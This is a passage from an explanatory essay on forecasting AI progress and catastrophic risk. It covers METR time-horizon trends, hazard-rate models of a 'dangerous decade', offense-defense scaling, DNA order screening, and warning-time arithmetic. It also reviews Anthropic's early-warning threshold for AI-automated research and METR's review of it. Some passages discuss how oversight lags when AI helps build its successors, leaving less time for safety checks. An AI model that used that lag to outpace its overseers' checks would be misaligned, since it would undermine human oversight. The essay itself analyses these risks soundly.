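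METR had warned about part of this gap. Its contractors start each task without background, as a new employee would, while a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time. METR has also found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on open-ended research that points the same way. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. The best two sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, and people would have needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. Newer models may do better.

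A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 22 months at the pace METR has measured since 2023, and Naam himself notes that a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% task length rose far more slowly from June to October than the trend on METR's chart.

Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly support him. They include agents' success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the success rates at the midpoint of each range gives a rough time horizon for each month.

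| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the implied task length doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while at 80% success it hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve far below the range OpenAI reported, and because researchers probably gave agents different work as the agents improved. But the pattern would explain how both sides can cite real data. Agents have got much better at long tasks while still failing too often at short ones. Success also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

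### Is half the time good enough?

Critics object that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since an employee who failed at half of all assignments would not keep the job. Raising the bar shortens the task length considerably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers fix β at about 0.58, and the same curve gives a task length of about seven seconds at 99%.

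The seven-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR says that measuring 99% success would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that a model with a long time horizon can fail often on easy work.

METR says the trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates have been very similar, so a stricter standard gives shorter time horizons but a similar growth rate. Opus 4.5 was an exception, with an 80% time horizon no better than those of older models. The 80% figure then recovered, and Naam puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

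Letting a model retry a task helps less than one might expect. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so more attempts would not have raised its success rate much past two-thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the product is a program that either runs or doesn't, and hard when it is a research plan.

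### What a doubling time horizon implies

Forecasts depend heavily on which reading is used. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, METR's three doubling times give these dates for reaching a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month (160 hours) or a year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
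| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5 hours instead of 12 would make both dates about five months later, and starting from 66 hours would make them almost eleven months earlier. If there is a ceiling below 160 hours, neither milestone will be reached.

Even a model with a time horizon of a month or a year might not replace a worker for that long. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job. Experienced employees know things about their work that a newcomer would not, METR's test tasks come mostly from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting levels.

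People also disagree about what is growing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, as each degree is an equal increase in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. The time horizon partly avoids this objection, because minutes are real units and a claim about when the number will double can be right or wrong. But going from two seconds to four may not be the same gain in ability as going from one month to two, and usefulness need not double with either.

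Revenue is a more direct measure of usefulness, though an imperfect one, since competition can push prices far below what a product is worth. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of eightfold in 2026. The total could accelerate like this even if no company's growth sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

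Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate can keep rising this way only until the faster company earns nearly all of the revenue. After that, it can rise further only if the faster company's own growth rate rises.

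## How risks and benefits grow with the technology

Time horizons and revenue figures show what a technology can do and what people will pay for it, but not how dangerous it is. Forecasting the danger also requires estimating how many people could cause a disaster and how likely each is to do so. In their unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) let both numbers grow as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

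### More actors, and each more dangerous

Suppose 100 laboratories work with something dangerous, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in t years is 0.99999^(100t), so the risk reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after 3,000 years.

Now let the number of laboratories double every T years. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It grows along with the number of laboratories, so

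h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

where h0 is the hazard rate today. Adding up the hazard from now until time t gives (h0·T/ln 2)(2^(t/T) − 1), and the chance of no catastrophe by then is

exp(−(h0·T/ln 2)(2^(t/T) − 1))

The risk is 5% when the added-up hazard reaches 0.051 (−ln 0.95) and 95% when it reaches 3.0 (−ln 0.05), which is 58 times as high. If the starting hazard h0 is small, several doublings have passed by the time the risk reaches 5%, and from then on the added-up hazard doubles roughly every T years. Going from 5% to 95% therefore takes about log2(58), or 5.9, doublings for any small h0. That is about 12 years if T is two years and 3.4 years if T is seven months.

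The starting hazard affects only when those years begin. This table uses a doubling time of two years.

| Hazard rate today | Risk reaches 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 21.6 years | 29.1 years | 33.3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 15.0 years | 22.5 years | 26.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 8.5 years | 15.8 years | 20.0 years |

A tenfold error in h0 moves every date by log2(10), or 3.3, doublings, which is less than seven years here.

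The draft compares this pattern with human ageing, which provides a rough check on the formula. An adult's chance of dying doubles about every eight years, so by the formula about 47 years should pass between the age by which 5% of a generation has died and the age by which 95% has. In rich countries those ages are about 50 and 97. The formula works for ageing because death rates double steadily, but nobody has measured the hazard rate of a global catastrophe.

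Shovelain and Turchin got a somewhat shorter span, partly because of two mistakes. They say the number of actors doubles every two years, but their growth term, e^(0.5t), doubles every 1.4 years. They also multiply the current number of actors by all the years that have passed, as if everyone had been there from the start. Their curve goes from 5% to 95% in about seven years. Correcting both mistakes stretches this to 12 years, so the model still produces a "dangerous decade", though a slightly longer one. Their suggestion that it could begin in the 2020s is based only on the starting risk they assumed.

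If each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe also doubles every T years, the hazard rate quadruples in that time and the span halves to 2.9 doublings. The draft instead makes the chance per actor an exponential of an exponential, so catastrophe becomes almost certain within a single doubling. The yearly chance per actor then starts at 0.016% and in under three years passes 100%, which is impossible for a probability. One of the queries left in the text is about how to prevent this.

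All these versions assume that the hazard rate grows in proportion to the technology's capability. More generally, if the hazard rate is proportional to capability raised to some power b, the span is 5.9/b doublings of capability, which is 5.9 when b is 1 and about 12 when b is 0.5. When b is 0, the hazard rate doesn't grow as the technology improves. The argument therefore depends heavily on b, and the draft has little evidence about its value.

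### A black ball in the urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar concern in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but his argument doesn't depend on a growth curve. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which represent beneficial inventions, and balls in various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

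Bostrom's example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom concludes that people were lucky.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15%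 of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

The urn fits the model above if every invention has the same small chance of being a black ball. The hazard rate is then proportional to the pace of invention. If that pace doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claimed, the cumulative risk would rise from 5% to 95% in 59 years.

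Bostrom also calculates that halving the number of people who want to destroy everything might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many deaths each person could cause. The range from a million deaths to everyone alive covers about 13 doublings, and halving the number of attackers offsets one of them, or about 8% of the range. Similarly, in the growth model, halving the number of dangerous actors delays the catastrophe by one doubling time.

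Some dangers depend on incentives rather than on how many people can get the technology. Bostrom's examples include weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and activities such as burning fossil fuels, in which millions of people each do a little damage. Better technology can improve these incentives. Strategists widely believe that the nuclear balance between the superpowers became more stable in the mid-1960s, once both sides had missiles, especially on submarines, that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. The arsenals nevertheless kept growing until 1986, when there were 70,000 warheads.

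Bostrom thinks protection against every kind of black ball would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones monitored by software, and calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about how such a system might go wrong. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that anyone who considers extreme cases for more government should also consider extreme cases against it. A dictator controlling a worldwide surveillance system would be an obvious example.

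### Has harm kept pace?

Hanson also doubts the common claim that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had not seen a data series that shows this for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who also studied S-curves, plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. It rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams.

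This is good evidence that b has been low for individuals. The evidence is weaker for small groups, since in 2001 nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people using airliners other people had built. Nuclear weapons spread slowly too. Only nine states had them 73 years after Hiroshima. That is about three doublings, or one every 23 years. Physicists everywhere knew the principle, but enriched uranium and plutonium remained hard to make.

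The number of new computer viruses grew much faster. According to the draft, it rose a thousandfold in the 1980s, from about one a year, and by the 2010s attackers were releasing around a million pieces of malicious software a day. That is about 28 doublings of the yearly rate, though many were slight variations on one another. Some of the damage was serious, and around 2000 a 15-year-old could take leading shopping sites offline. But after four decades of this growth, no computer virus has caused a global catastrophe, so each virus's chance of causing one must have been extremely small or have fallen a long way.

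It is only partly reassuring that harm from attacks hasn't risen, because a complicated attack can fail entirely unless every step succeeds. Attackers may be getting better at every step even while all their attacks still fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but when it released anthrax in Tokyo, nobody fell ill.

### Screening orders for DNA

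Biotechnology is the draft's main example of a danger that spreads as prices fall. Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send, and biologists use the service every day for medical research. Someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus, so many of the larger companies compare orders with the genomes of known pathogens and check who is buying.

Shovelain and Turchin judge progress by the cost of reading DNA. That cost had fallen less than 200,000-fold by 2022, though they say it fell by a factor of tens of millions in two decades. An attacker would also need to write DNA, and the cost of that has fallen more slowly.

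In the model, screening reduces the hazard rate. If it stops a share s of dangerous orders, the hazard falls to 1 − s times its previous level, and the whole curve shifts later by log2(1/(1 − s)) doubling times.

| Share of dangerous orders stopped | Delay in doublings | Delay if the hazard doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 7 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 13 years |
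| 99.9% | 10 | 20 years |

Screening of a fixed quality therefore delays the hazard by a fixed amount of time. To keep the hazard steady, the companies would have to halve the share that gets through each time the number of possible attackers doubles.

They would also have to cover nearly the whole market. Attackers will look for a company that doesn't screen, so even if nine companies in ten screened perfectly, screening would stop fewer than 90% of attackers. Bostrom therefore suggests having a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

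Besides DNA, a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They want better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Three independent checks that each stopped 90% of attempts would let through one in a thousand. In practice more may get through, because someone who can get past one check may be better than average at getting past the others.

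The growth model also treats actors as independent, which can make its forecasts too high or too low. The first people to use a new laboratory technique are few and easy to vet, so the early hazard may be lower than the model predicts from their number. But one successful attack may inspire imitators. The model leaves out learning too, although a small disaster could prompt governments to act.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

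Cheaper technology helps defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask which side gains when both invest more. Their clearest model concerns flaws in software. A system has N flaws that its makers don't know about. The attackers find A of them and the defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders fix all of theirs. As long as neither side has found all N, the number of flaws the attackers can use is on average

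A · (1 − D/N)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side can find one in the first year, and the number each can find doubles every year.

| Year | Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 23 |
| 7 | all 100 | 0 |

The number of usable flaws nearly doubles every year for the first few years, and extending that trend would give about 100 in year 7. There are none that year, because the defenders have found them all. If the defenders find only half as many flaws as the attackers, the peak is about twice as high, but the danger ends only one year later than it otherwise would.

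Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. While armies are small, an attacker can concentrate on gaps in the line. Once they are large enough, the defender can fill the whole front. They conclude that growth will favour attack at first and defence later if four conditions hold:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- Defenders can eventually afford to defend every point fully.
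- At lower levels of spending, some points are poorly covered.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missiles fired at a ship probably don't meet the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. If the attacker fires twice as many missiles and the ship fires twice as many interceptors, twice as many missiles get through on average.

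Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to later research. Vaccines seem to fail the second condition, since nobody could prepare one for every virus someone might make. Clean indoor air might meet it, because the same filters remove any airborne germ, but nearly every crowded building would need them. The fourth condition is harder for defenders to meet with pathogens than with software, because a pathogen that gets through at one point can spread to everyone else.

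The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers write and the time defenders take to fix the ones they find. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking because they are poorly defended today. But they note that programs have for years found flaws faster than people can, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

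### Slow adoption and the single user

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will transform society over decades, even if its abilities grow quickly. In a guide to their argument on the website AI as Normal Technology, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a technology, not when a laboratory develops it. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt.

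Narayanan's historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. According to 2024 figures, about 40% of American adults used generative models, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan estimates that the resulting gain in labour productivity is less than one percentage point.

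Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by AI Futures Project, quotes the original essay's example of a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. In such fields, according to the original essay, adoption lags decades behind innovation.

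This argument is strong for benefits, as the solar farms still waiting for transmission lines show, but much weaker for deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue instead that people can manage the risks of misuse through defence.

A technology can cause a disaster years before it delivers most of its benefits. Suppose a technology starts with 100,000 users and will eventually have 100 million, with the number of users doubling every year at first. If the yearly benefits are proportional to the number of users, they reach half their eventual level after about ten years, when 50 million people have adopted it. If one user in a million would cause a disaster with it, the first such person is likely to appear after a little over three years, when there are a million users. At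 that point the technology provides only about 1% of its eventual yearly benefit.

The calculation assumes that a dangerous user needs nothing besides the technology. An attacker who also has to set up a laboratory and learn to run it faces some of the same delays as a hospital, though not those caused by regulators and committees. The calculation also assumes that early users are no more trustworthy than later ones. If the developer gives only hospitals and vetted researchers access for the first few years, the benefits can begin before most potential attackers can use the technology.

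Narayanan objects that such restrictions make the eventual shock more sudden. If a government limits a technology to ten organisations while the number that could otherwise have used it doubles every year, a leak after ten years multiplies the number of users about a thousandfold at once. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to delay its spread by only a few months, because openly published models are not far behind the best ones, and would rather work on making society resilient. But the two policies can work together. A delay is nearly useless unless defenders use it to fix flaws or install filters.

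### Benefits by the same arithmetic

The hazard-rate formula also applies to good events. If the yearly chance of discovering a cure starts small and doubles every two years, the cumulative chance rises from 5% to 95% in about 12 years. A patient group could therefore be right to expect no cure within ten years, even though one is likely within twenty.

Risks and benefits usually grow together, and a simple calculation shows how much the speed matters. Let the yearly benefit of technology be B0 now and double every T years, let the hazard rate start at h0 and double at the same pace, and suppose that a catastrophe would end all further benefits. The benefit in any year is then always B0/h0 times the hazard rate. Multiply the hazard rate by the chance of surviving until that year, add this up over all time, and the result is the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, which is 1. The expected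 total benefit before the catastrophe is therefore

B0 / h0

and T has dropped out. With a hazard rate today of 1 in 10,000 a year, people can expect 10,000 times the present yearly benefit in all, whether technology doubles every two years or every twenty. Faster growth brings the benefits and the catastrophe forward together. With a two-year doubling time the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after 22 years, and with a twenty-year one after 158. People alive today would see far more of the benefits under fast growth, but they would also probably still be alive when the catastrophe came. Halving the hazard that comes with each unit of progress doubles the total at any speed.

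The result holds only if that hazard does not depend on the speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse show why it might in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they imagine the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first moon landing would follow the first non-stop flight across the Pacific by less than four years. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926 and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

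The same events would just happen faster if everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, but people would not think or negotiate ten times as quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some defences, such as finding software flaws, would speed up, but treaties and elections would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect enormous benefits, including much longer healthy lives and material abundance for everyone. They hope AI advisers will help people decide, but some of the hard decisions will come before the advisers are good enough to help.

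Kurzweil thinks that the technology will supply its own defences. In his 2001 reply to Bill Joy, he cited the computer virus, a self-replicating threat that had not existed a few decades before. Programmers had developed defences quickly enough to keep the damage well below the benefits of computers, although their profession was not licensed. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that people would defend themselves more vigorously against something that did. They may try harder, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine as fast as a software company can send a correction to millions of computers, which it can do in a day.

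Defences also have to improve faster than the dangers grow. If the power to attack and the power to defend both double every ten years, the hazard rate stays the same and the cumulative risk keeps rising. The three cases below all start from a hazard rate of 1% a year.

| Hazard rate | Risk after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years | 13% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
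| Stays at 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Halves every 10 years | 7% | 13% | 13% |

The total risk stops growing only in the last case, at just over 13%, and this requires defences to keep improving faster than attacks permanently.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on what already exists. A virus that would be deadly to one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles would have been less dangerous if an effective shield had been invented first. Nielsen fears that some recipes would have no defence, whatever order things were invented in, and thinks that people are likely to discover recipes for ruin eventually if research continues under today's institutions.

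Bostrom likewise recommends slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because it could make bombs easier to build while making nuclear power only slightly cheaper. He would put more money into systems that detect disease outbreaks, which would help against natural epidemics even if nobody ever started an artificial one.

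## How much warning there would be

Better detection of disease outbreaks helps only if it leaves enough time to act. That time depends on how fast cases double and how long people take to notice and respond.

### The arithmetic of an alarm

Suppose a danger first becomes visible at level d, serious harm begins at the threshold D, and the danger doubles every T months. It needs log2(D/d) doublings to get from one level to the other. If measuring it and publishing the result take L months, the warning time is

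T · log2(D/d) − L

An instrument that detects the danger at half the previous level adds only one doubling time to the warning. That is seven months for a danger that doubles every seven months, and less than three days for an epidemic growing as fast as Britain's was in March 2020.

The formula also gives the level at which an alarm has to sound. If a response takes R months, and can begin only after the delay L, the alarm must sound at

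D · 2^(−(R+L)/T)

The table assumes an 18-month response and a three-month delay, so in every row harm is 21 months away when the alarm sounds. The last column gives the time left as estimated by extending the current pace in a straight line.

| Doubling time | Level at which the alarm must sound | Time left, by a straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 55% of the dangerous level | 2.4 years |
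| 12 months | 30% | 3.4 years |
| 7 months | one eighth | 5.9 years |
| 3.5 months | one sixty-fourth | 26.5 years |

Suppose an official is warned that harm is less than two years away. With the shortest doubling time, a linear projection from the current level and pace would put it a quarter of a century away. The warning would seem absurdly premature to an official who thinks linearly, even though it leaves no time to spare.

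Waiting for a measurable risk of catastrophe is no safer. Under the growing hazard rate described earlier, the accumulated risk rises from 5% to 95% in about 5.9 doublings, or 21 months if the hazard rate doubles every 3.5 months. If a government took three months to act after the risk reached 5%, and its response took another 18 months, the accumulated risk would be about 95% by the time it finished.

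These figures hold only if T stays constant. If feedback shortens each doubling to 71% of the last, the three doublings take 15 months instead of 21, leaving 12 months for the response instead of 18. The figures also depend on knowing D. If the true threshold might be ten times lower than the best guess, a cautious alarm has to go off 3.3 doublings earlier, which for a seven-month doubling time means at one eightieth of the best guess instead of one eighth.

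Tests of AI ability can also become unreliable as AIs improve. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, and METR had already called its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours. Suppose serious harm began with AIs that could do a month's work, or 160 hours. The last 3.3 doublings before that point would fall outside the reliable range, and at a doubling time of 131 days they would take about 14 months.

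### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this problem with AI now. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). Its introduction, quoted in barnoldlaw (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems are improving quickly but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* notes that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, and that acting without enough evidence carries risks of its own. The experts recommend no particular policy.

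In the formula, the time spent collecting evidence is part of L. If a technology's capability doubles every seven months, a careful two-year study describes systems about one eleventh as capable as those in use when it is published. A quicker, rougher study would be more up to date but easier to dismiss.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were publishing an update between editions. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AIs could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours, more than one and a half doublings. They added that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. A warning triggered when a company used a certain amount of computing for training would have missed much of this progress.

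### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic has set itself an alarm for the danger that AI will speed up its own development. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for dealing with dangerous abilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026, under which the company crosses the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

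- Its AI's overall capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Anthropic calls this doubling of the pace "a potential early warning". In the worst version of the threat, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, progress compounds until a single year brings the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing.

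The length of the warning depends on which end of Anthropic's range is considered dangerous. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective computing already grows about tenfold a year. The alarm level is twice that pace, or a hundredfold a year, and the bottom of Anthropic's range is three times that pace, or a thousandfold a year. The bottom of the range is therefore only one and a half times as fast as the alarm level, while the top is five times as fast. If the pace doubled every year after the alarm, progress would reach the bottom of the range in seven months and the top in two years and four months. A company that needed 21 months to prepare would be ready before progress reached the top, but 14 months too late for the bottom.

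Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company judged the risk from automated research to be low and thought the threshold had not been reached, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

On 5 November, the evaluation organisation METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July. METR's researchers started work on 12 August, four weeks after that date, and finished eleven weeks later, on 29 October. Publication took another week.

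| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | Doublings in 113 days |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 0.6 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 0.9 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 1.3 |

The warning was therefore about one doubling late, if the threshold really had been crossed. METR thinks the delay did little harm because the catastrophe was still some way off. The same delay would matter much more closer to the danger, and the doubling time may be getting shorter. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that when AI helps build its successor, each new model arrives sooner, so there is less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on the next.

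People also read the threshold differently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Part of the difficulty is that the second condition depends on how much of a speed-up AI has caused, which nobody can observe directly. According to Anthropic (2026), readers of the February version could have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant the pace of overall progress. Also in February, the company admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

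In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but thought the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the danger does.

One such indicator is the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads, meaning that it does most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That is nearly five doublings in six months, and fewer than two more would bring it to 100%. Anyone who checked in February would have seen Claude leading almost none of the work. However, Anthropic does the scoring itself, and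 Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

A warning is also useful only if people respond to it well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals on a public list, including protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, central logs of all important development work, and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. It planned to finish them by the time its models reached the threshold. After reading the August report, thezvi judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them, and that even the full list would not be enough.

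### Waiting for a fire alarm

A warning does little good if nobody wants to be the first to react to it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) bases its case on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% reported it when two actors in the room ignored it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish in front of the others.

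A fire alarm removes that fear. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he writes that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but makes it socially acceptable to leave. He argues that there will be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, because no event will make everyone agree that it is close, at least until it is too late to matter.

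Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to give warning. He wrote that key technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists working on them. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and he flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, three years before he produced one in a reactor in Chicago. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts had been too pessimistic. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite history, since it had been described as ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

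Katja Grace, whose study of technological jumps appeared earlier, answered him in her 2021 essay "Beyond fire alarms". She thinks the fire alarm is the wrong model for how the public comes to take a danger seriously. Many things can prompt a group to act when it is holding back as the students did, and people deal with plenty of large, slow dangers without a single decisive signal. She also doubts that embarrassment explains all of the students' behaviour, since other people's calm is some evidence that there is no fire.

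Events since then support Yudkowsky on the narrow question of whether people would agree on a signal. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists tests that people once proposed, such as chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars. AIs have passed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. The article also gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. AIs reached that standard in July 2025, and the argument went on as before. According to Mother Jones, the best models were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics by November 2026. That month, a sceptic who takes AI seriously argued in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts.

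But Grace seems right that people can act without an agreed signal. METR's November findings affected specialists much as a fire alarm might have. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), a researcher who studies intelligence explosions says the speed-up was much larger than he had expected. Yet the AI companies had been saying similar things in public for months, and thezvi wondered why anyone had needed METR to repeat them. Perhaps hearing it from an outside group made it respectable to believe the companies' own staff.

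### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had a more hopeful reason for expecting a warning. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already changing the world dramatically. He reasoned that when many companies compete to build something valuable, one of them will usually sell an inferior version as soon as it is useful. He applied the same argument to feedback, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it.

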